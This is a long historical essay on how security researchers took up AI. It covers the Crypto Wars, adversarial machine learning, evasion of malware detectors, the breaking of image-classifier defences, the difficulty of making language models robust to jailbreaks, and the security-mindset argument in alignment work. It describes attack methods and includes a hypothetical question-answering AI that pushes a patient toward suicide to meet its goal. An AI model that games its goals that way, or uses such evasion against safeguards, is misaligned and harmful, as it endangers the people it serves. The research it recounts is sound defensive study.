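# Security Expertise in AI Research: How Security Practitioners Came to Work on AI in the Public Interest

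## Computer security and AI research before 2018

Computer security is the practice of protecting computer systems, and the people who depend on them, from deliberate misuse. Security practitioners find, exploit or fix weaknesses. They work in companies, governments and universities, or as independent hackers. In the second half of the 2010s, some of them turned to artificial intelligence (AI). They attacked machine-learning models to see how the models failed, advised the laboratories that built them, and took part in public arguments over AI policy. They brought working methods that most AI researchers lacked, and a habit of political argument that the profession had developed during a long dispute with the US government over encryption in the 1990s.

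### Planning for an opponent

A reliable program has to keep working when parts fail at random. A secure program has to keep working when an intelligent attacker tries repeatedly to cause the worst failure at the worst moment. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001), in his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, called this "programming Satan's computer", a phrase he took from Anderson and Roger Needham. If one input in a billion crashes a program, a reliability engineer may reasonably leave the fault alone, but an attacker who finds that input will send it every time.

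Schneier later described how security practitioners think in his essay *The Security Mindset*, using SmartWater as an example. SmartWater is a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police.

Machine learning grew up on a more trusting assumption. A programmer who cannot write down the rules for recognising spam collects emails that people have already labelled, and an algorithm picks the function that fits the labels best. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, give the standard form:

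f* = argmin Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its correct label, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. The algorithm chooses the function in some family that has the smallest total penalty on the training set. Researchers then report its average score on test data they held back. This method makes sense if future data come from the same distribution as the training data, an assumption called stationarity. Spammers have a strong incentive to violate that assumption. A filter that classifies 99 per cent of test emails correctly offers little protection against someone who can keep rewriting a message until the filter gets it wrong.

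### Terms of the trade

A *threat model* is a description of who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can do. A company that runs a payroll program, for example, may fear a thief on the internet who can reach only the login page, or a clerk with a valid password who is curious about colleagues' salaries. These two attackers call for different defences. Few organisations face every kind of attacker, so Anderson, in his textbook *Security Engineering*, considers helping clients work out their own threat model part of the engineer's job.

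A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can use. A payroll program has one if it shows a clerk any salary record whose number the clerk types in, without checking whether the clerk is allowed to see it. A *red team* attacks a system with its owner's permission to find such weaknesses. A payroll company might hire one to spend two weeks playing a dishonest clerk.

Under *coordinated disclosure*, an outsider who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public, so that the company can have a patch ready. Older texts call this "responsible disclosure". The coordination centre CERT/CC dropped that name because, according to its guide *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, vendors thought it irresponsible to publish without a patch, finders thought it irresponsible to patch slowly, and the term did not settle the disagreement. A *bug bounty* is a standing offer of payment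 to outsiders who report flaws. By 2017 the US Defense Department had one, as CyberScoop reported. *Dual-use* describes anything that serves both good and harmful purposes. For example, a scanner that lists every payroll server still missing its patch is useful to both administrators and attackers.

### The Crypto Wars

Security researchers learned to argue with governments through disputes over encryption, a dual-use technology. For most of the twentieth century, soldiers, spies and diplomats were almost the only people who had strong ciphers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. US law treated encryption products as munitions, so anyone who wanted to export them, or even offer free encryption software for download, needed an arms-control licence.

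In April 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. The chip would strongly encrypt telephone calls, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's key "in escrow" for wiretaps. Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, investigated what stopped users from keeping the strong encryption while disabling the government's access. Blaze (2011) recounts his findings in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*.

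Before a conversation, the chips exchanged a 128-bit block containing the chip's serial number, the key for that conversation (itself encrypted under the chip's escrowed key) and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had accepted this block, but it could test only the checksum because it had no way to verify the other chip's serial number or encrypted key. Since a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, Blaze could feed the chip made-up blocks until one passed. He could then hold an encrypted conversation that a wiretapper with the escrowed keys could not decrypt. The threat model was unusual because the "attacker" was a customer who wanted privacy and the party at risk was the government.

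Blaze sent a draft to his contacts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which had designed the chip's cipher, so that they would not be surprised. In May 1994 a copy reached the *New York Times*. AT&T was selling a telephone device built around Clipper, and some of its executives did not understand why their own laboratory would publish the paper. The managers of Bell Laboratories defended publication, arguing that a scientist's job was to tell the truth.

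It seems that the technical critics gave opponents of key escrow good reasons to reject it, and that much of the pressure to abandon it was commercial. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, call Blaze's discovery the final blow to Clipper. But key escrow outlived the chip by several years, and the White House did not lift nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption until September 1999. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a later history, attributes the end of the policy to industry's argument that escrow would hold back the global growth of US technology companies. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, say that their 1997 study of the risks and costs of escrow helped policymakers decide, but they also name pressure from industry and resistance in the European Union.

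*Keys Under Doormats* has fifteen authors, including Blaze, Diffie and Schneier. They came together because the director of the FBI and the British prime minister were again asking for access to encrypted messages. The paper argues on engineering grounds that guaranteed access would rule out the good practice of deleting keys immediately after use, add complexity that can hide flaws, and make whoever stored the access keys a target for attackers. It also asks officials to publish concrete technical requirements so that outsiders can check them for flaws. The next year, the FBI tried to force Apple to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy*, published by Brookings, places that episode in the same series of disputes.

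The line continued into November 2026, when a British tribunal confirmed that the government had served Apple with a secret notice aimed at the encryption of iCloud accounts (Martin, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, 2026). Schneier was still writing about the matter that December, in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* (2026).

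By 2008, some security practitioners saw this kind of argument as part of their job. Anderson (2008), writing about wasteful responses to terrorism, argued that security engineers have "a duty to contribute to the political debate". Schneier, in *The Importance of Security Engineering*, gave a practical reason: legislators will make laws about security whether or not they understand it, and those who do not understand it will make harmful laws. People who did this work were later called public-interest technologists.

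### Spam, malware and the first attacks on learning systems

Spam filters were among the first learning systems that people had a financial reason to attack. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates research on such attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, showed how to fool a linear filter. A linear filter scores a message by adding up the weights of its words. A spammer can misspell the words that count most heavily against the message and add words common in honest mail, and a human reader can still understand it.

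Real spammers adapted just as fast. In 2005 they began putting their text inside attached pictures. Filter makers responded by fingerprinting known images and using software to read the text in pictures. The spammers then added visual noise to the pictures, making them resemble the distorted-letter puzzles (CAPTCHAs) that websites used to block spammers' bots.

Barreno and colleagues generalized from such episodes to a scheme that classifies attacks in three ways. The first is whether the attacker can tamper with the training data or can only probe the finished system. The second is whether the attack gets something harmful past the system or causes so many errors that people switch it off. The third is how specific the attack is, on a scale from one chosen target to any target. For example, an intruder might feed a network monitor misleading traffic while it is learning, until it blocks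 so many legitimate connections that the administrator disables it.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless or stop a victim from receiving particular emails. The subject became known as adversarial machine learning, which Huang, Joseph and colleagues define in *Adversarial Machine Learning* as the study of effective machine learning against an adversarial opponent.

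Biggio and Roli write the attacker's problem as an optimisation, and it makes a useful contrast with the learner's. Let x be an input whose true class is k, and let f_l(x) be the classifier's confidence that x belongs to class l. The attacker looks for an altered input x′ that will

maximise [ max f_l(x′) over l ≠ k ] − f_k(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max.

The attacker searches all inputs within a permitted distance, d_max, of the original for the one on which the classifier is most confidently wrong. Training, by contrast, minimised the total loss over typical cases. Biggio and Roli accordingly recommend that testers raise d_max step by step and plot how accuracy falls. Of two classifiers, the one that scores better on clean data may lose its accuracy at a smaller d_max.

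Designers can easily skip this test, as a case from 2013 shows. Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files, and they supposed that the classifier's nonlinearity protected it. Biggio and Roli attribute this result to the attack, which was better suited to linear classifiers. They and their colleagues wrote an attack that followed the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the classifier's output most, and it defeated nonlinear classifiers as well. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method against PDF detectors like their own and found them vulnerable.

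Deep-learning researchers found similar attacks while studying a different question. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what image-recognition networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer. They expected the background or the object to change visibly, but the changes were almost imperceptible. These "adversarial examples" prompted many papers from 2014 onwards. Biggio and Roli complain that many of the researchers dated the subject from that year and rediscovered published techniques, such as using a stand-in model to prepare attacks on a model that the attacker cannot inspect. Biggio and Roli had a stake in the question because they had published earlier work themselves. Still, the older work was available to anyone who looked. A major machine-learning conference had hosted a workshop on the subject in 2007, and AISec,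 a yearly workshop on AI and security, reached its tenth edition in 2017.

### What drew practitioners to AI

By then security companies were selling products that used machine learning. Traditional antivirus software compares files with signatures of known malware, so it misses anything new, while a trained model can sometimes recognise a malicious program that nobody has catalogued. By 2012 Microsoft's researchers had begun using deep learning to classify malware. According to USENIX, the computing association, the security company CrowdStrike put a detector based wholly on machine learning on VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with many vendors' products. Attackers can also use VirusTotal to see which products fail to detect a new piece of malware.

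Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson, data scientists at the security company Endgame, automated that kind of trial and error with researchers at the University of Virginia. Filar described the work in CyberWire's podcast *Three pillars of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Their program altered a malicious Windows file, submitted it to a detector, and received a verdict of good or bad, or in some cases a score. Through reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward, it learned which sequences of changes got a file past the detector. The changes had to leave the malware in working order, a constraint that people who alter photographs do not face. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the resulting paper, also shows how the evasive files can be used to train a stronger detector. Filar said that nobody had yet seen criminals use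 AI in cyberattacks, because cheaper methods still worked, but he thought that better defences might change that.

Attacks were also becoming more automated. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between systems that found, exploited and repaired software vulnerabilities without human control. CPS-VO's *AI Cybersecurity Workshop Keynotes* lists a later talk by Yan Shoshitaishvili, whose team Shellphish came third, on how an opponent might mislead and hijack such systems. The contest was a landmark for automation more than for machine learning. David Brumley, another competitor, told a later workshop that learning had helped mainly in deciding how to use limited time.

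Meanwhile, misuse had become visible to the general public. Russia had interfered in the 2016 US presidential election, and late in 2017 "deepfakes" appeared online, images and videos in which software had put one person's face on another's body. Filar was struck by how little skill this kind of forgery now required. The comedian Jordan Peele, for a warning video, had used a ready-made lip-synchronising model to make Barack Obama appear to speak a script Peele supplied. Filar said a person could have the idea, get the technology and finish a piece of political propaganda before lunch. He also doubted that legislators, who had just questioned Facebook's chief executive about data collection, were ready for the harder technical questions to come.

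### What practitioners thought of AI in 2018 and 2019

On 11 May 2018, 122 people from security companies and universities gathered in Atlanta for a one-day conference on security and AI. Parker-Wood (2018), in *USENIX Security and AI Networking Conference*, summarises the talks. Elie Bursztein of Google observed that training data for security soon go out of date because phishing emails change constantly, whereas a cat today looks much like a cat of a hundred years ago. He advised giving attackers as little feedback as possible. David Freeman of Facebook pointed out that attackers also undermine the usual test of a new model, which is to try it on a few users before releasing it to everyone. If the abuse stops, the engineers cannot tell whether the spammers gave up or adapted. Others had found that simple methods could be effective. At the travel site Kayak, counts of traffic caught most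 of the unwanted bots.

Most of the speakers in Atlanta built such systems for a living. Doubts were sharper at a 2019 workshop of the US National Academies, attended by officials, academics and company researchers. According to the National Academies' record of the *Wrap-Up Discussion*, Phil Venables of Goldman Sachs complained of a lack of viable products, and Sven Krasser of CrowdStrike said that many products advertised as machine learning hardly used it. Alex Kantchelian of Google noted that the intrusion detectors then in use generally relied on hand-written rules. Wenke Lee of Georgia Tech took that as a sign that industry was some ten years behind the research, but Jay Stokes of Microsoft cited malware detection as a success.

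They disagreed about the future too. A data scientist from US Cyber Command thought attackers were more likely than defenders to adopt AI, largely because defenders did not trust it. Kathleen Fisher of Tufts University said software able to find vulnerabilities and write exploits at machine speed would change everything. She expected building such software to be difficult and take years, but saw the fluent text of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had just announced, as some evidence to the contrary.

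Andrew Gardner of Symantec, opening the Atlanta conference, said that the security and machine-learning communities "have tended to work apart", and Lee told the National Academies much the same a year later. John Manferdelli of Northeastern University attributed this to the fields' separate standards for publication, under which work that falls between them may earn a researcher little credit in either.

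## Security researchers test defences for image classifiers, 2016–2019

David Wagner, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Nicholas Carlini, a doctoral student there, were security researchers who encountered those separate standards in 2016. They submitted a paper on making image classifiers fail to a European security conference. The conference rejected it, and one reviewer told them that it was not a computer security paper and that they should try a machine-learning venue. The paper appeared at another security conference instead. Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, noted that it had become the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a security conference.

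### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err, such as a spam message misspelt to evade a filter. In image recognition, researchers usually use the term for a picture with a nearly invisible change that makes the model mislabel it.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" for images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them, and showed that these alterations have little in common with ordinary noise. A classifier still labelled 51 per cent of handwritten digits correctly after the researchers added so much random noise that a person could hardly read them. Calculated changes a small fraction as strong reduced the targeted classifiers' accuracy to zero. The researchers also made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier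 of the time, label randomly chosen pictures as ostriches. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear model, every pixel adds a small amount to the score, so slightly changing thousands of pixels, each in the harmful direction, can change the total a lot without visibly altering the image. The researchers also tried a remedy called *adversarial training*, in which they generated such images during training and taught the network their correct labels.

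### Why Wagner and Carlini took it up

Wagner had spent his career analysing the security of mobile-phone networks, Wi-Fi and electronic voting machines. Carlini had been finding security flaws since his first year at Berkeley, when he discovered that he could change any student's enrolment if the student visited a web page he controlled. He later reported about a hundred flaws in web applications. In his first research paper, he and Wagner reported security holes in more than half of the Chrome extensions they examined. Carlini later wrote that he had "accidentally perfectly prepared" himself for adversarial examples by spending half his doctorate on attack papers. He gave most of the credit to luck, since deep learning had just become popular and nobody had yet written down the easy ideas.

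In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) gave security reasons for their work, pointing out that engineers were starting to use neural networks in self-driving cars, malware detectors and voice assistants. A malware detector fails at its job if a slight change to a harmful file lets it through. Earlier researchers had produced sounds that phones obey as commands but people do not recognise as speech, so a video playing in the room could make a phone open a malicious website.

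In *Why I attack* (2024), a reply to a professor whose defences he had broken, Carlini wrote that he studies attacks because he likes solving puzzles, not from any fundamental desire to do good. He also thought the work important, because nobody can fix a system without knowing that it is broken. It seems fair to believe him on both points. The research benefited the public whether or not the researchers intended it to.

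### Measuring robustness

The usual test of a classifier gives its average performance on natural inputs. To measure robustness, a tester looks at the worst input near each natural one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write a common version as

E over (x, y) of [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ].

Here x is a natural input, y its correct label and L the penalty for the model's answer f(x′). D is the distance between two inputs, and ε (epsilon) is the attacker's limit, which Biggio and Roli called d_max. The formula takes the highest penalty within that limit for each natural input and averages these penalties. Researchers often report the result as accuracy under attack. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly, and 60 of those 90 have a neighbour within ε that it mislabels, its accuracy under attack is 30 per cent.

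The distance D can be the number of pixels changed, the straight-line distance between the two pictures, or the largest change to any one pixel. None of these matches human eyesight very well, as Carlini and Wagner said in 2016. They used all three because earlier researchers had.

There are far too many inputs within ε to check them all for the maximum, so in practice a tester runs an attack and reports the worst input it finds. A weak attack misses bad inputs and makes the model look robust. Researchers could instead try to prove that no bad input existed, but in 2016 this was much harder and every attempt relied on approximations. Defences were therefore usually judged by the strongest attack their inventors had tried.

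### Defensive distillation

In 2016 one of the most promising defences was *defensive distillation*. Its inventors trained one network in a modified way and recorded its confidence in each possible label ("probably a 7, perhaps a 1"). They then trained a second network to reproduce those confidences. They hoped this would remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lie. In their tests, the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

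In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported in a short paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, that a slightly modified standard attack fooled the distilled network on 96.4 per cent of images, changing 4.7 per cent of the pixels on average. The same month, two of the defence's inventors, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it did stop two published attacks. Both results can be true, because distillation made the numbers inside the network so extreme that standard attacks no longer worked, but it did not remove the adversarial examples. In August, Carlini and Wagner followed with a longer paper, which the European conference would reject, presenting three new attacks that succeeded on every image they tried, against both distilled and ordinary networks.

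In October 2017, Wagner gave the opening keynote, *Security and Machine Learning*, at ACM CCS, a leading security conference held in Dallas. According to Synced's *David Wagner on Adversarial Machine Learning at ACM CCS'17* (2017), he told the audience that "no known effective defense exists" and that training on adversarial examples could do no more than improve matters. He did not say yes when someone asked whether it would ever be possible to eliminate all adversarial examples.

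### Nine defences at one conference

Researchers still proposed new defences, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted a batch of them for 2018. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine that were claimed to be robust even against an attacker who knows everything about the model. They left out two papers that offered mathematical proofs and one that considered only attackers without inside knowledge.

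They found that seven of the nine defences relied on hiding the gradient, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. They kept to each paper's threat model, including its limit on how far the attacker may change a picture. With a larger limit they could easily have fooled any of these models, but that would not have contradicted the papers' claims.

| Defence | How it works | Pictures | Accuracy left under attack |
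|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Recodes each colour value as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs that lie oddly far from their neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or reassembles the picture first | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off parts of the network at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
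| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and borders at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Redraws the picture with a generative model | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on pictures made to fool the model | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on pictures made to fool an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

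The rows are not strictly comparable. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits and by far the easiest of the three, CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet has a thousand classes. The permitted changes to the images also differ. The limit for adversarial training was 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or 8 steps out of 256, and the limit for the cascade version was about half that. Some inventors had combined their method with adversarial training, but the table gives results for the method alone. The neighbour-distance detector's inventors said they had never meant it as a defence, though they had argued that it was hard to evade.

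An attacker uses a classifier's gradient to work out how to change an image so that the classifier mislabels it. These defences made the gradient hard to use, but images that could fool the classifier still existed. Thermometer encoding turns smooth colour values into steps, so the gradient is zero except at the edges of the steps. The randomised defences produced a different gradient each time it was calculated. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN put the image through such a long chain of calculation that the gradient shrank to nothing or became too large to use. Athalye and colleagues worked out usable estimates of the gradients and used them to find images that fooled the defended classifiers.

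The researchers who proposed random resizing had considered a stronger attack that covered many more of the random variations, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The strongest attack they tried left the classifier with 32.8 per cent accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues later reduced that accuracy to zero.

The inventors of thermometer encoding had reported that their best version, which also used adversarial training, kept 80 per cent accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but only 67 per cent against adversarial examples made using a different model. An attacker can ignore extra knowledge, so having it should never make an attack weaker, and the full-knowledge attack must have been flawed. A better full-knowledge attack reduced the same model's accuracy to 30 per cent, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

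Defense-GAN's 55 per cent accuracy under attack overstates how well it works. Athalye and colleagues showed that its generative model could produce digits that fool the classifier, so a perfect version of the defence would have had no accuracy left. The real program held out in part because its imperfections also hindered the attackers.

Adversarial training was the defence that held up. Athalye and colleagues tested the version developed by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which chooses the network's weights to minimise the quantity in the formula above. The network therefore trains on the worst nearby input instead of the natural one. Athalye and colleagues could not push its accuracy under attack below what Mądry's group had claimed, though at 47 per cent an attacker still succeeds more often than not. The cascade version also held up to its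 claims, which were modest and based on tests with a strong attack. Athalye and colleagues noted that others had found adversarial training hard to apply to ImageNet, and that training against one kind of small change gives only limited protection against other kinds.

The paper won a best-paper award at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, so the field was willing to recognise its critics. Carlini recalls that in these early years, when he and his colleagues broke a defence, they told its inventors and checked their own results for errors, but saw no reason to delay publication because hardly anyone was using such models yet.

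### Rules for a fair test

Some of the people who had built or broken these defences then wrote down how to test one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* has nine authors, including Carlini, Athalye, Mądry, Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot. Carlini had broken Papernot's defensive distillation three years earlier. Most of the paper's advice comes from computer security.

They ask first for a stated threat model, partly because a scientific claim should be testable. An experiment can contradict the claim that a model keeps 90 per cent accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker knows everything. "Our model is robust" is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because someone allowed to repaint the whole picture will always succeed. Critics have to keep to the threat model too. If they break the model with a kind of change that the paper never claimed it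 could resist, they may have learnt something useful but have not refuted the paper.

They apply *Kerckhoffs' principle*, which dates from 1883 and which cryptographers treat as basic, and assume that the attacker knows how the system works. A defender may keep a small secret, like a cipher's key, but it must be easy to replace if it leaks, and the attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each picture meet these conditions, but a fixed secret number added to every output does not, because an attacker who knows roughly what the output should have been can recover the number by subtraction.

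Carlini and colleagues put most emphasis on testing a defence against *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with full knowledge of how that defence works. Older attacks show very little about a new defence because they were tuned to other targets. Carlini and colleagues want the inventors of a defence to try as hard as they can to break it once it is finished. They also provide a long checklist, but warn readers not to follow it blindly, since a useless defence could satisfy every item.

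They also give a reason to search for worst cases even when there is no attacker. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion, and an engineer tries a million random inputs. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 99.9 per cent, so the engineer will almost certainly conclude that the system never fails. For an even chance of seeing a failure, the engineer would need some 693 million trials. An adversary who searches for the failure might find it quickly, and if a capable adversary searches hard and finds nothing, that is decent evidence that the system will not fail by chance either.

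Carlini compared the field with older branches of security in a talk that August, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, and credited the comparison to David Evans (Carlini, 2019). Cryptographers may call a cipher broken if someone raises an attacker's chance of success from one in 2¹²⁸ to one in 2¹²⁷. In machine learning, people called a defence broken only if an attack always worked, not if it worked half the time. Carlini wrote on one slide, "We are crypto pre-Shannon", meaning that the field was like cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical theory in the 1940s.

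### Toy games and real attackers

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised more than fifty papers on defences, arguing that even a perfectly conducted test may be irrelevant to real attackers. In nearly all of the papers, the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture, may change it by at most ε, and wins if the model mislabels it. Gilmer and colleagues called such contests "toy games". They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make an undetectable change to a given input, and could not find a compelling case.

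Their best-known example is the stop sign. Many papers discussed the risk that someone might subtly alter a sign to make a self-driving car misread it. That takes expertise and may not work, whereas anybody can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down. Another example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past a copyright filter. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with cropped edges and a strange border. Malware writers do not start from a randomly chosen file, and they do not care how much of it they change as long as it works.

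They also described what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will get the next picture wrong. Every defence they surveyed is vulnerable to it, because every model makes some mistakes, and many of the defences make the attack more likely to succeed by raising the ordinary error rate. They also tested Mądry's defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under its own rules. When they scribbled on the background but left the digits legible, its accuracy fell to zero.

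Goodfellow, a co-author who had helped to set up the small-change problem, disagreed with part of the paper, which prints his dissent. He held that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can easily find and reuse them. How much ordinary accuracy to give up then depends on how often an attacker is present. In one of the paper's comparisons, a defended model was worth the lost accuracy only if attackers using that method were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time.

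Carlini and colleagues replied in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, conceding that the small-change threat model is "highly limited" and does not match real threats well. But a real attacker can usually do everything the attacker in that model can, and more. A model that fails against an attacker limited to tiny changes will therefore almost certainly fail against one without that limit.

I think this reply works for attack papers but much less well for defence papers, which Gilmer and colleagues were criticising. A model that loses the easy game would also lose a harder one, but a model that wins it may not win a harder one, as the scribbled digits show, and may be less accurate on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow had hoped that a solution to the toy problem would carry over to other problems, but in his paper with Gilmer he reported that the best solutions so far had not. Carlini partly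 came round to this view, and wrote in 2022 that he and Wagner should have made clear that other kinds of change matter too.

### From pictures to language models

The rules led more researchers to try adaptive attacks on their own defences, but did little to make the defences stronger. Carlini (2020) reported in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that he, Florian Tramèr and two others had tested thirteen newer defences and broken them all. Ten of the papers had tried an adaptive attack, which was progress, but those attacks were too weak, and the defences failed in much the same way as those of 2018. Carlini blamed a shortage of qualified reviewers, the difficulty of learning to think like an attacker, and incentives, since a researcher who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish.

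He told The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind* that by early 2025 models usually kept 50 to 70 per cent accuracy against the kind of attack they had trained on. At 70 per cent accuracy, an attacker who makes four independent attempts has a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of succeeding at least once. The weakness that Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 is also still a puzzle, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a theoretical paper on it.

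Carlini joined Google's AI research group in 2018, and in March 2025 announced in *Career Update* that he was moving to Anthropic to continue the same line of research. Wagner's current work includes the security of generative AI, according to Dark Reading's *David Wagner*. Both followed the field towards large language models, where Carlini thinks the problems are worse.

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argue in *Position* that ten years of work on small, well-defined problems produced little, and that researchers have moved on to bigger and vaguer ones. An image classifier fails when it calls a cat a dog, but a language model fails when it produces something harmful, which nobody has formally defined. Work on language models also has no equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an image. A small limit made sense for pictures because turning a cat into a dog and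 getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. But a language model should not give instructions for a bomb whatever the user types, so every possible text counts as a permitted input.

The methods of 2018 work less well on language models. Text is made of separate words that cannot be changed by tiny amounts, so following a gradient works badly, and people who write attacks by hand still do better than automated search. Defenders therefore have no strong adaptive attack to run as a routine test. Results are also hard to judge, because researchers often ask a second language model whether an answer is harmful, and that model makes mistakes and can itself be attacked. Companies also change their models without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's work. When researchers have retested defences for language models, they have found that the original evaluations overstated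 the strength of several.

Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that the field is at last studying real security instead of toy problems, which is roughly what Gilmer and colleagues had asked for. Another is that several imperfect safeguards may be enough when combined, and newer models do seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept some of this, but they see hardly any improvement in how models behave in the worst case, as distinct from on average. They would like researchers to say whether a paper demonstrates a real danger or advances the science. They think a loose definition of harm may be good enough for demonstrating a danger, but for advancing the science they recommend small formal problems of the kind that Gilmer and colleagues had criticised, arguing that a field unable to solve those has little hope of solving the rest.

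## The argument that AI safety needs a security mindset, 2016–2017

While Carlini and Wagner were breaking image classifiers, another group was borrowing from computer security to work on AI *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. They worried mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or outdo people at nearly any mental task. No AGI existed yet for them to attack, so they adopted what Schneier had called the *security mindset*, the habit of asking how a system could fail and distrusting unproven assumptions that it will not.

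### From ant farms to AGI

Schneier (2008), in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, a column for *Wired*, recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card to send to the manufacturer for the ants. The friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a customer wrote down. He thought engineers concentrate on making things work and seldom ask how someone could make them fail. He suspected that the habit of asking this was harder to teach than cryptography, and he recommended it to everyone.

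Luke Muehlhauser applied the idea to AI five years later. He then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Berkeley nonprofit that studied how to make AGI safe. In MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* (2013), he complained that writers on machine ethics kept asking how a proposed solution would work but rarely asked how it would fail. One such proposal was an AI that only answers questions, printing whatever text it predicts will achieve a given goal. Viliam Bur had pointed out that if a patient asked it for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, it could print that the patient was certain to die soon, predict that the patient would commit suicide on reading this, and count the disease as gone at no cost. In this example, nobody attacked the machine, and it did what its designers asked.

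Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI looked for researchers who tended to think of such failures. He added that there was no sense in being infinitely sceptical of every result that might help.

### Hiding a password file, or hashing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, developed the idea most fully in two fictional dialogues between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) distinguishes ordinary paranoia from the full security mindset. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks, including strange and clever ones, and blocking each of them, which many good programmers can do. The full security mindset also requires designing a system so that its safety rests on a few simple assumptions, because any of the designer's beliefs may be wrong.

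Suppose a computer keeps its users' passwords in a file, and the programmer fears that someone will read it. An ordinary paranoid puts the file in a specially protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting the file and hiding the key somewhere else, so that a thief has to steal two things. Coral asks why she does not encrypt the key too, and keep going until she has hidden seven keys in seven places. If the thief had a one-in-ten chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million only if the chances were independent. But a thief who has the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can read the other six keys in the same way. The extra code that hides the keys may even contain the bug that lets the thief in.

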